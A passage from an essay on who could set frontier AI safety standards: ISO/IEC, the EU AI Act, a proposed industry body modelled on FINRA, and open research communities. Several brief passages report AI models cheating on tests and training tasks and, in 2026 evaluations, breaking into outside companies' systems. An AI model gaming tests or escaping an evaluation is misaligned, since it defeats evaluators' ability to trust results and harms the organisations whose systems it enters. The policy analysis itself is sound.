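Under the standard, each company decides how much risk is too much. One developer might refuse to release any model that can break into a corporate network unaided, while another might release such a model to customers who promise not to misuse it. Both could conform if they had set their criteria in advance, applied them and kept the records. The company also chooses its own tests and pass marks, so the standard would not settle how to score a model that cheats, as GPT-5.6 Sol did.

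ISO's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (ISO/IEC 42001, 2023) describes a way to manage risks across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". A certificate for it therefore gives a buyer almost no information about a model's capability.

But the standard does address whether a company follows its own rules, which testing a model cannot show. An outside auditor can compare the developer's written criteria with the records of a release. The text also names no particular model or test, so it doesn't go out of date when a new model appears. Roberts and Ziosi cite Anthropic and Infosys among the organisations that have begun to use it, though their interviewees described this as an exception to generally low use of international AI standards.

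### What the standards experts reported

Roberts and Ziosi conducted 50 interviews with people who write standards, people at competing organisations, and people in government and business who use the standards. They wanted this mix because people who write standards have an interest in producing more of them. One interviewee said that some standards writers see every problem as one that standards can solve.

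The interviews were about fairness in language models. For example, a model that sorts job applications might favour men's names because employers in its training data hired more men. Roberts and Ziosi picked fairness because it is a complex but relatively mature policy area. The interviewees generally thought international standards could help, but they described four difficulties.

The first was adoption. Companies have little technical need for these standards, and they face too many overlapping documents. The Frontier Model Forum (an industry group), MLCommons (a consortium that builds AI tests) and the safety institutes all publish guidance, usually faster than ISO and in closer contact with developers. Interviewees felt overwhelmed by the choice, and a company can pick whichever document suits it best.

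Participation was also uneven. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Another said that large technology companies pay experts to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil-society experts struggle to find five. Some said that multinational companies gain influence over several countries' votes by placing staff on their national committees. Delegations from poorer countries were smaller and often abstained. NIST and Britain's AI Standards Hub have invited people outside the committees to comment on early drafts, but some civil-society groups doubted that commenting would give them real influence.

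Fairness also raises questions of value that engineers can't settle by measurement. Under a US rule of thumb, a hiring process is suspect if one group's success rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's. If an employer hires 50 of 100 male applicants and 41 of 100 female applicants, the ratio is 82%, so the process passes. One interviewee said that a standard based on this rule would be illegal to use in Britain. An ISO/IEC report on bias treats it as a kind of inaccuracy and doesn't directly address what is fair.

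Finally, the technology changes faster than the committees can work. An ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months. Researchers have well-tested ways to reduce bias in software that sorts people into categories, but they agree much less on how to measure fairness in the text a language model writes. ISO and IEC have faster procedures, including one that lets an outside organisation submit its own specification. These are still slow compared with AI development, and the lighter scrutiny makes it easier for a company to get its own text approved. Wider participation can make the delay worse, because newcomers sometimes reopen nearly settled questions.

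ITU's *Annual AI Governance Report 2025* lists much the same problems. Most of them are taken from Roberts and Ziosi, so the report isn't independent confirmation, but ITU is one of the bodies under criticism and does not dispute the findings.

### Leaving the newest problems to others

Roberts and Ziosi considered whether newer organisations should replace the formal bodies, as the IETF did when OSI failed. They rejected this because AI safety standards, unlike internet protocols, need outside pressure, and ISO and IEC already have links to governments and certification schemes that can apply some of it.

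They recommend that formal bodies stick to "trailing-edge" problems, which people already understand fairly well, and find partners for the "leading-edge" ones. For example, a standard could require developers to test each model for bias before release and keep the results, while MLCommons maintained the test and updated it every few months. Shipping containers don't need this second layer because a standard for their dimensions and strength contains everything a manufacturer has to know.

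SC 42 already has some of these partners. ISO lists MLCommons and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, among the organisations with a formal liaison to the committee, but it lists no AI safety institute. This may be partly because ISO/IEC's rules require liaison organisations to be multinational and have members, and a national institute meets neither condition. An institute's staff can still join through their country's standards body, and a network of institutes might qualify for a liaison.

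### From fairness to catastrophic risk

The four difficulties carry over unevenly from fairness to catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon.

Speed would probably be a bigger problem. Dangerous abilities tend to appear first in the newest models, and a committee that needed 38 months to write a test would have to start before anyone had built the models the test was for. Adoption would be about as hard, for the same reasons.

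Differences in values might cause less trouble for standards on catastrophic risk. Governments disagree about what makes hiring fair, but few would defend a model that teaches people to spread a disease. They would still have to agree on how much risk of disaster is acceptable, and a country that hosts a leading developer might accept more than its neighbours.

Broad participation improves a fairness standard, because people in different countries know different languages, laws and forms of discrimination. It could be a disadvantage in testing for weapons knowledge, because a good test may contain details that no government wants to circulate among 45 delegations. Researchers also have less evidence about catastrophic risks. They can measure how a model treats thousands of job applicants, but they have no record of AI catastrophes against which to check whether a test predicts them. The formal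 bodies struggled with fairness even though it was easier in these respects.

Some of the work on catastrophic risk is routine, though. Developers have to protect their models' weights from theft, for example, and companies have long experience keeping valuable files safe. ISO/IEC 27001, an older information security standard, already covers that kind of work.

### How European law makes a standard worth following

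The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The Act states these duties in general terms, so a company may struggle to know whether it has done enough. It can reduce this uncertainty by following a harmonised standard, which a European standards body writes at the European Commission's request.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission first reviews each finished standard. If the text accurately reflects the law, the Commission submits it for reference in the EU's Official Journal, which gives it a "presumption of conformity". Authorities presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company may comply another way, but it then has to show that it meets those requirements. In the earlier example of five developers, less legal work and risk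 could be the extra reward that makes the safety measure worth adopting.

In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 European countries, to write these standards. Euronews (2025) reported that the standards were due by August 2025 but would not be ready until 2026. Adam Leon Smith, who has edited documents for SC 42, blamed the delay on the number and complexity of the standards, a very large and diverse committee, and legal requirements that no international standard covered.

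In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC took what their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) called exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, and a draft that did well in the public enquiry would skip the final vote. Comments from the enquiry would have to wait for the next version. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus. Their concern was reasonable, because broad agreement is a large part of what a formal body has to offer.

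The first standard for the Act, EN 18286, covers quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* dates its approval to June 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, the standard took legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal. That was about 41 months after the original request.

By then the EU had postponed the duties that the standard was supposed to explain. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law moved their start date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. A company that follows EN 18286 today is therefore presumed to meet a duty that does not yet apply. The standard depended on the law to give companies a reason to adopt it, but the law was delayed partly because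 the standards were late.

Frontier developers' duties fall mainly under a separate part of the Act, on general-purpose models. No harmonised standard covers these duties yet, so the Act lets developers use a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until one does. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission has endorsed it. It came out in July 2025, eleven months before CEN and CENELEC approved their first standard for the Act. It also covers matters that ISO/IEC 42001 does not, such as how long outside evaluators should have with a model. But following the code does not give developers the presumption of conformity that following a harmonised standard would.

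The code's history supports Roberts and Ziosi's advice to leave new problems to faster groups. It also suggests that a formal body might turn a code into a standard once developers and evaluators have learned which parts work.

### World trade rules

Trade law gives international standards some influence outside Europe. The World Trade Organization (WTO) Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade encourages countries to base their technical regulations on international standards where these exist. Roberts and Ziosi note that the WTO formally recognises ISO, IEC and ITU as sources of such standards. For example, if Brazil wanted to regulate AI in imported medical scanners and ISO had a suitable standard, Brazil would be expected to start from it. A manufacturer could then design one scanner for several countries.

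A government can depart from an international standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for its aims, and this exception is broad enough that national rules often differ. An international standard may also have little role in a particular law, as ISO/IEC 42001 shows in the EU. It became a European standard in April 2026, but the Estonian standards body's catalogue entry, EVS's *Information technology* (2026), lists no EU directive or regulation for it. European standards bodies wrote EN 18286 for the AI Act instead, although BSI describes the two standards as aligned.

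The trade agreement also binds governments, not developers. If no country regulates frontier models, the agreement gives developers no reason to follow ISO standards. Because it covers trade in goods, it may not apply to a model that customers use over the internet.

### How well do they fit the role?

The formal bodies have a good claim to legitimacy. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that governments and industry generally respect these bodies for their established procedures. Their membership is also much broader than that of the safety institutes' network, which began without China. In SC 42, American and Chinese experts work under the same rules, and their countries have equal votes. Fort thinks ISO and IEC have been fairly successful at getting countries to cooperate on technical AI standards.

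She is more doubtful about ITU, a United Nations agency that works in a more political setting. Critics have accused it of letting through weak or politically motivated proposals, and some large American companies have stopped taking part. Its AI standards also mostly concern telecommunications, such as machine learning in 5G networks, so it has less to offer on frontier models.

ISO and IEC clearly have the first of the four features of a technical steward, since they maintain shared documents and take responsibility for revising them.

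Their work is only partly public. National bodies circulate drafts for comment at the enquiry stage, but reading SC 42's working documents requires a user account, and there is little public information about who proposed or drafted a standard. ISO/IEC 42001 costs 225 Swiss francs, whereas RFCs are free. A large developer would hardly notice the price, but it discourages students and small charities from checking the text for mistakes. ISO and IEC rely on income from sales, so they could not easily make every standard free, though SC 42 did support doing so for its AI terminology standard.

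Outsiders can take part through a national body or a liaison organisation. Some have done so successfully, including ANEC, which represents consumers in European standards work and contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. Someone without an employer's support will find taking part this way much harder than posting to an IETF mailing list. Europe's committee has also had disputes about access. A complainant to the European Ombudsman had questioned the Commission about CEN and CENELEC's transparency rules and the range of experts on their AI committee.

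Formal standards bodies are weakest on the last feature, getting people to follow their decisions without legal force. Some companies have adopted ISO/IEC 42001 voluntarily, mostly to get a certificate they can show customers. They were willing to do so because the standard lets each company set its own limits, and it would be much harder to persuade them to adopt one that set strict limits on frontier models. European law could make developers take such a standard seriously, but the Commission would then decide whether it had legal weight. The EU could also postpone the legal duties behind the standard, as it has just done with the duties for high-risk AI systems.

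## Could the AI companies set up their own steward?

The AI companies could set up a body to write common test methods and rules for reporting incidents, since they have the models, many of the experts and plenty of money. It would be much harder for that body to discipline the companies, because a member could leave and keep selling its models. In September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning such a body, without government oversight.

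### The Frontier Model Forum

The leading developers already have a joint safety organisation, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum publishes papers on subjects such as testing models for dangerous knowledge of biology, and it helped set up a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats, worrying capabilities and weaknesses in their models.

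The sharing is useful, and outsiders could hardly do it for the companies. If Anthropic finds a wording that gets round its model's refusals, the same wording may well work on Google's model, and Google can fix the problem before a criminal tries it. But the Forum has no power to make a member run a test, delay a release or publish a result.

### From a federal body to a private one

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed something stronger on 14 July 2026. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* suggests a US standards body under federal oversight, funded mostly by industry, with independent experts and open-source representatives on its board. The body would choose benchmarks (standard tests) and treat any model that scored above certain thresholds as a frontier model, whether open or closed and whatever its country of origin.

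At first, companies would volunteer these models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the review had proved reliable, a model would have to pass it before a company could offer it in the United States. Thirty days is about 21 working days, close to what the EU's code of practice treats as enough for most evaluations, but that is Hassabis's maximum. He wants the body to update its tests perhaps every three months and eventually to write secret ones, so that companies could not tune their models to pass. The body might also coordinate a slowdown in development.

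Hassabis wanted the body working before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred a federal agency, like the Federal Aviation Administration, that could block releases from the day it opened.

Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* cites a Bloomberg report that White House officials were reviewing a proposal like Hassabis's within three days of his essay, with the involvement of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The plan then stalled. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed it, according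 to 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to reach an industry consensus before the government got involved.

### What the three companies were planning

OpenAI has confirmed only that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body based on Hassabis's idea, The Straits Times reported. The other details come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information, a technology news site. According to its 24 September article, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the companies hoped to launch the body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. No reliable report of a launch had appeared by December.

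Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* lists the tasks that the sources described:

- support outside organisations that test models before release
- write guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents
- define what the companies' voluntary safety promises require in practice
- set qualifications for the independent auditors who assess models and companies

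Defining exactly what the companies are promising could do a lot of good. OpenAI and Anthropic made similar promises to outside evaluators and then gave them quite different access. If a standard specified which systems evaluators must be able to see and which staff they may question, the public could tell whether a company had kept its promise.

The working group had not decided whether the Standards Authority would test models itself. The US government's testing centre already tests models, but some members thought it had too few resources and wanted to add their own evaluations. It was also unclear which companies would belong. 李 reports that the group did not expect to include Meta and many open-source developers in the first round, though it might cover them later if their models crossed its thresholds. Stan adds that nobody had set out the Authority's enforcement powers.

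The people considered to lead it came from both sides of American politics. For chief executive, the group had considered Sriram Krishnan, a former adviser to the Trump White House, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed science policy under President Biden. Its list of possible chairs included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and the investor David Friedberg. The companies had reportedly approached Krishnan, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), but 李 notes that they had not formally contacted everyone on the list.

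It would be hard to find scientific advisers who know the subject well and have no stake in the results. The group presumably thought of Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano as possible advisers because both are extremely knowledgeable. But Barnes runs METR, whose staff might need the auditor qualifications that the Standards Authority set, and Christiano advises the government's testing centre and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation.

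### Why brokers obey FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the three companies took as their model, is a private non-profit that oversees American brokers. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes how FINRA writes and enforces rules, watches the markets for manipulation, licenses people who work in the industry and resolves disputes. FINRA's members pay for this work through fees.

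FINRA's authority rests on federal law. Nearly every firm that trades shares and bonds for the public has to join, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA. Suppose a broker secretly buys shares just before filling a customer's large order for them, so that it profits when the order pushes up the price. FINRA can demand the broker's records, question its staff, fine it and, in a serious case, expel it. An expelled firm can no longer do most of its business, but it can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

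| | FINRA | Standards Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to join | Nearly all brokers who deal with the public | Nobody |
| Who supervises it | The SEC, which must approve most changes to its rules | No government body |
| How it gets information | It can demand records and testimony from members | Undecided, and only with the companies' agreement |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Not set out |
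| What an expelled firm loses | The right to do most of its business | Whatever membership was worth |

An AI body could copy some of these powers by contract. Its members might agree in advance to pay a fine if they released a model without a required test. But a company that wanted to skip the test could resign first, so the fine would have little effect if it were larger than the value of membership. Let *F* be the fine and *V* what the company would lose by leaving, such as shared warnings about security flaws or customers who trust the body's certificate. The penalty that the company actually faces is the smaller of the two:

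min(*F*, *V*).

In the earlier example of five developers, each saved 1 by refusing a safety measure. If the fine for refusing is 5 but membership is worth only 0.4, a developer comes out 0.6 ahead by refusing the measure and resigning. Raising the fine to 50 makes no difference, because a developer that resigns avoids it. FINRA can impose large fines because a broker that left would lose most of its income, and ICANN can discipline a registry because the registry needs its entry in the root zone.

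Membership of the Standards Authority could become more valuable if people outside the industry relied on it, for instance if a bank bought only from members. State law could also supply the compulsion that the industry body lacks. Tam's *United States* notes that Illinois will require annual independent audits of compliance from 2028, while California already makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. If Illinois accepted auditors with the Standards Authority's qualifications, developers would have a practical reason to help maintain those qualifications.

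### What rivals may agree on

American antitrust law allows competitors to cooperate on many technical matters, but courts and regulators scrutinize agreements that limit what the competitors sell or keep others out of the market. Two developers can normally tell each other about a security flaw or publish a common way to measure how often a model helps with a cyberattack. They take a much greater legal risk if they agree to release their next models six months later than planned, because customers would have to wait for a better product and neither company would fear losing them to the other.

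A good motive might not make such an agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled on the case of a professional society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to careless work and dangerous buildings. The court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI companies that agreed to slow down might face the same objection.

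Standards bodies can break the law by excluding a rival's product. In the 1980s, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring recruited about 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic pipes. They won by four votes, and the Supreme Court later ruled that they were not immune from an antitrust claim. A frontier AI body would invite a similar claim if its founders wrote a test that open-weight models failed for reasons unrelated to safety. A 2004 law limits the damages a standards body pays if it notifies the government and has open, balanced procedures, but the limit does not cover participating companies.

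Federal supervision would have reduced the antitrust risk of cooperating. In 1975 the Supreme Court rejected an antitrust challenge to the fixed commissions that New York Stock Exchange members charged, because Congress had given the SEC power to oversee those commissions. The three AI companies lost the chance of similar protection when the federal version of their plan stalled, though they would still have needed a suitable law to get it.

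Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* reports a lawsuit accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of illegally agreeing to reduce the quality of their products and slow their improvement. Amodei had said that companies would need a narrow government waiver to discuss pacing development. An industry body is at less legal risk if it standardises measurements and leaves each company to decide how to respond to the results. But it then couldn't hold back a dangerous model, which is what many people most want it to do.

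### Promises to the White House and in Paris

On 29 September 2026, five days after the report about the Standards Authority, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each promised to monitor its models during training and use, set up an internal team to oversee the monitoring, have an outside party assess its practices, and appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the findings.

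The accord is voluntary. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that campaigns for stronger protection, thinks its promises add little to what the leading companies had already offered. The Center gives more weight to a sentence saying the companies will meet regularly to establish safety standards, which might serve as the waiver Amodei wanted. That seems optimistic, because the government can decide not to bring a case, but a White House statement does not stop private plaintiffs from suing.

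In December, administration officials met the companies and set dates, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. By 31 December 2026 each company was to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how its controls would detect models entering computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 it was to have minimum standards for those controls and "aim to" hold the first meeting of its board committee.

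These deadlines make the accord easier to check, since it will be clear on 1 January whether a company has an auditor. But the companies choose their own auditors, and nothing in the reported terms makes the audits comparable. One auditor might spend a month attacking the controls while another only reads the company's account of them. The Standards Authority's proposed qualifications for auditors could reduce that difference. Meta and Nvidia, whose chiefs had opposed the federal body, signed the accord, which left each company in charge of its own technology.

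Anthropic, OpenAI, France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere were among the companies that signed the Paris Declaration of November 2026. BetaKit reports that they agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong to stop the damage spreading. The US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign. It was unclear how anyone would enforce the promises.

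Google's absence from an international agreement on common standards casts some doubt on the idea that one industry body could serve the whole world. Google was helping to plan an American standards body with two partners, both of which had signed the agreement. The agreement remains open to new signatories.

The Appia Foundation has taken a more technical approach, with open specifications for assessing AI. In principle, an auditor in Nairobi and a developer in California could follow the same specification without joining an organisation, as programmers do with the IETF's documents. An auditor would still depend on the developer for access to an unreleased model.

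A company can also withdraw a promise. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to pause development unilaterally if it lacked adequate safety measures. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* describes a statement that the Center for AI Safety published on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The statement's signatories accused the company of abandoning its principles. They included two Nobel laureates and both supporters and opponents of faster AI development. Public criticism is a penalty of a kind, but the stock market still valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion.

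### The case for self-regulation

The companies know things about their models that outsiders find out slowly, if at all. An engineer who has watched a model cheat on hundreds of training tasks has a good idea of how it might cheat on a safety test. Many of the people who can design such tests work for the companies, which can pay them far more than a government can. A body supported by the companies could hire some of these people and buy enough computing power to run large evaluations.

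A steward set up by the companies could also change its tests quickly. On Hassabis's three-month schedule, it could update them about 12 times in the 36 months that ISO and IEC normally allow for a standard to reach its final vote. The companies showed with the Model Context Protocol that they can agree on a common specification within months, although that protocol helped each of them sell its products.

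Access to models is perhaps the companies' strongest advantage. The British safety institute has lost access to some new models for reasons it could not control, but the founders of the Standards Authority could supply their own. However, the Council on Foreign Relations article warns that a body with early access to every company's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Some of its findings would also be national secrets, which it would have to protect without becoming a branch of the intelligence services.

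### The case against it

A company that pays for its own examination has a reason to prefer a lenient examiner. The Council on Foreign Relations paper compares this to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate investments the banks wanted to sell, and could switch agencies if they disliked a rating. With a single industry body, companies could no longer choose their examiner, but the body's founders could still cut its budget or appoint friendlier directors.

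FINRA deals with this partly by having more public than industry governors on its board. Critics still worry that the public governors may acquire industry ties over time. The article therefore recommends separating the sources of funding as well as the people. Neutral funders would pay for the specifications that define a safe or properly tested model. The companies would pay for shared testing equipment, perhaps through the test-building consortium MLCommons, and evaluation would be a third, separate function. This looks workable for the specifications, which are cheap to write compared with the cost of running frontier models. Neutral funding for the evaluations would be harder to find.

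Competitors have a different complaint. In September, Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs rules but objects to a few companies writing them. Two months later his company signed the Paris call, which is consistent with that position. The founders of the Standards Authority would choose the benchmarks that determine which models need review, and by changing a threshold slightly they could subject a rival to weeks of testing or exempt a model of their own.

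The public has even less influence than Cohere. People who might lose their jobs or have their bank accounts emptied by an AI agent have an interest in the standards, but they don't submit models or pay fees. The Council on Foreign Relations paper predicts that people will distrust a body that measures only what companies and security agencies fear. It also questions whether allies in Europe and Asia would readily accept an American industry body as the judge of international standards.

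The companies could fix some of these faults without new legislation by publishing drafts, giving outsiders seats on the board and letting rivals appeal against thresholds. But these changes would not give the body power over a member that preferred to leave. 李 reports a broader criticism from a former participant in the Frontier Model Forum's work, who said that companies and policymakers sometimes set up a new organisation in response to public worry, and that doing so does not necessarily solve the problem.

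### Private bodies with a government licence

A reward might persuade developers to join where a fine would not. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government license and oversee several private bodies. A developer could choose one or none. If the body certified that the developer met a heightened standard of care, the developer would be protected from tort lawsuits (claims for compensation for injury or loss) over what its customers did with its models.

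If a criminal used a certified company's model to break into a pension fund, the fund could sue the criminal but not the developer. Ball compares the developer to a telephone company, which does not have to compensate the victims of a fraudster's calls. He thinks courts would struggle to decide which misuses a developer should have foreseen, because intelligence plays a part in almost everything people do. Lawsuits are also an expensive way to help victims, who receive only about half of the money paid out.

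Ball thinks a developer should still be liable, even with this protection, if its own model escapes from a test and starts defrauding people. Anthropic would therefore not be protected for incidents like those of 2026, when its models broke into outside companies' systems during evaluations.

In the five-developer example, the safety measure leaves a developer 1 worse off, so if certification requires the measure, developers will join only if the protection is worth more than 1 to them. For a developer with a 1% chance of paying 150 in damages, it is worth 1.5. If the chance is only 0.2%, the protection is worth 0.3 and the developer stays out. The scheme therefore works best where developers have good reason to fear lawsuits over misuse, which is the form of pressure that Ball considers badly suited to AI.

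Ball wants several bodies to compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. He also wants them to oversee whole companies instead of single models, which developers change almost weekly. But competition could bring back the problem of the rating agencies, with developers choosing the least demanding body. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom, though much would depend on whether the government had enough expertise to notice one.

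A licensed body could also pass safety information between competitors, who might break antitrust law by exchanging it directly. That is an advantage over the Standards Authority as reported. Ball's scheme would be voluntary, unlike the draft Great American AI Act, which would make frontier companies hire a licensed auditor. The scheme would still need legislation, because a private body cannot take away a victim's right to sue. American tort law is mostly state law, so unless Congress overrode the states, developers would be protected in only some of them.

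## Could open research communities become the steward?

Open research communities already maintain much of the software and many of the tests that people use to compare AI models, and they could do more of this work. But they can't inspect a closed model before its release or make its developer run a test. They also depend on companies for money and computing power. One of those companies, the chipmaker Nvidia, has agreed to buy the main website where they share models.

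### What the graduate students had

According to Bucknall and colleagues, an informal group of graduate students, rather than government officials or the contractors who built the network's hardware, designed ARPANET's first protocol for exchanging data between computers. The students called themselves the Network Working Group. The US Department of Defense paid for nearly all the early work on the internet, whereas companies have paid for almost all the agent protocols in use today.

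The network was meant to connect research computers like those at the students' universities, so the students could test a design on the machines it was for. Writing a protocol took time but little equipment, and every site on the network needed one.

AI researchers could do something similar if they had current models to experiment on, enough computing power to run them, and funders who left technical decisions to the researchers. Companies would also need a reason to adopt the results. They have a reason to adopt shared testing software, because it saves each of them from writing its own, but they have much less reason to adopt a test that might delay a product.

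### Four kinds of openness

People use the word "open" for four things that give outsiders quite different abilities.

| Kind | What is public | What an outsider can do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open standard | A specification, and usually the discussion behind it | Build a compatible product | TCP |
| Open-source software | A program's code, under a licence that permits changes | Run, inspect and alter the program | EleutherAI's testing software |
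| Open-weight model | The weights | Run and alter the model | Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 |
| Fully open model | The weights, training data and training code | Search the data and repeat the training | Ai2's Olmo models |

In CircleID, Charles Mok calls open-source and open-weight models "completely different and unrelated concepts from open standards". He is right that publishing a model does not create a common rule, but popular open software can become a standard. Developers used to share weights mostly in a file format that could hide a program, which would run when somebody loaded the model. Hugging Face, which runs a model-sharing website, wrote a safer format called safetensors and published the code. Many developers adopted it because it was free, loaded quickly and protected people who downloaded models.

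The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that approves open-source licences, defines open-source AI as something between an open-weight model and a fully open one. Developers must describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a similar system, but they may keep some of the data private. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, counted 16 notable open releases in a September 2026 report, and none included such a description, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

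Weights that anyone can download may still come with conditions. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reports that Alibaba released a small version of its Qwen 3.8-Max model under a permissive licence but restricted commercial use of the largest version. Lawyers also disagree about whether copyright, which most open-source licences rely on, covers weights. In August 2026 the Linux Foundation asked the Open Source Initiative to approve a licence written specifically for AI models. If developers agreed on one such licence, users would not have to read new terms for every model.

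### How a shared test gets corrected

Volunteers on a chat server started EleutherAI in 2020 to build an open counterpart to OpenAI's GPT-3, and it later became a non-profit. It maintains the Language Model Evaluation Harness, a free program that runs different models on the same questions and scores their answers.

Suppose a pharmacist wants to add a test about drug doses. She describes her plan on GitHub, the website where EleutherAI keeps the code. She writes a short file specifying where the questions are, how the program should word them and how it should score the answers. If the test's inventors have published their own software, the project's checklist includes a question about whether she has compared her version with theirs. Anyone can comment on her file before the maintainers decide whether to accept it. Each test has a version number, which goes up when a correction would change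 the scores, so readers can check whether two results came from the same version.

A dispute in 2023 showed why this matters. Hugging Face was using the Harness to rank open models, and users noticed that Meta's LLaMA 65B scored much lower there than in Meta's paper on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. When Hugging Face reran the test, the model scored about 64% with the code from MMLU's creators but only 49% with the Harness.

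The inventors' code compared the probabilities the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D. The Harness compared the probabilities of whole answers, including the words after the letter. Say the right answer is B, and the model gives B a probability of 0.5 and C a probability of 0.3. Each fragment of text after the letter has a probability of 0.8, and B's text has 12 fragments while C's has three. The whole answers then have these probabilities:

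B: 0.5 × 0.8^12 ≈ 0.03

C: 0.3 × 0.8^3 ≈ 0.15

The model's answer counts as right under the inventors' method but wrong under the other, partly because the right answer is longer. EleutherAI changed the Harness to match the inventors' method, and Hugging Face updated its ranking. Outsiders could trace the error because they had the code, the questions and the model.

Hugging Face closed that ranking in 2025, but companies including Nvidia and Cohere have used the Harness on their own models. The Harness works less well for closed models because their developers mostly don't reveal the probability of every possible answer. Testers then have to score the model's written answer instead, which can give a different result.

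Many other popular tests lack a common procedure. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis by the people who run the coding test WeirdML, looked at who had produced the scores for 17 tests. Only six had scores from a single independent evaluator who ran all the models under comparable conditions. An AI model did most of this audit and the human authors edited it lightly, so the count may contain mistakes.

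### A safety benchmark and a fully open model

The consortium MLCommons maintains a safety benchmark called AILuminate. The first full version, from December 2024, covered 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime and self-harm. Developers could practise on one set of prompts, but MLCommons graded their models on another set that it kept secret. A "Good" grade meant that a model gave between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many unsafe answers as a reference system.

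The practice prompts give developers some idea of the test, but outsiders have to trust MLCommons about the quality of the secret ones. A rating of "Good" is relative to other models and does not mean that a model is safe enough for a particular use.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, publishes the data and training code for its Olmo models as well as the weights, along with copies of the models saved at intervals during training. An outsider could search the data to check whether a model had learned from hacking guides, and could test the saved copies to see when a particular ability appeared.

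Open researchers can also train two versions of a model and compare them. In 2025, researchers from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute trained models of about 7 billion weights, some on ordinary data and others on data with material relevant to biological weapons removed. The filtered models did about as well as the others on unrelated tests, and it was much harder to teach them the missing material afterwards. But they could still use dangerous information included in a prompt. Any developer can try the method, although a result from such small models may not hold for a frontier model.

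### Four months behind

Open researchers can also work with the much more capable open-weight models that companies publish. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that the best of these had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January.

For each day of the period, Epoch AI took the open-weight model with the highest score on its index, which combines many tests. It then found the most recent date on which the leading model was not clearly better. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch AI instead required the open model to have the higher central estimate, the average lag rose to six months.

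In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) made a similar comparison on 3 December using another index. The table compares his result and two others with Epoch AI's.

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Combined score on many tests | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task a model can complete, from METR's data | About 4.4 months |
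| Raschka, December 2026 | Combined score on another set of tests | 93 days for the best open-weight model, 177 for the best American one |
| WeirdML team, 2026 | Scores on 17 separate tests | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |

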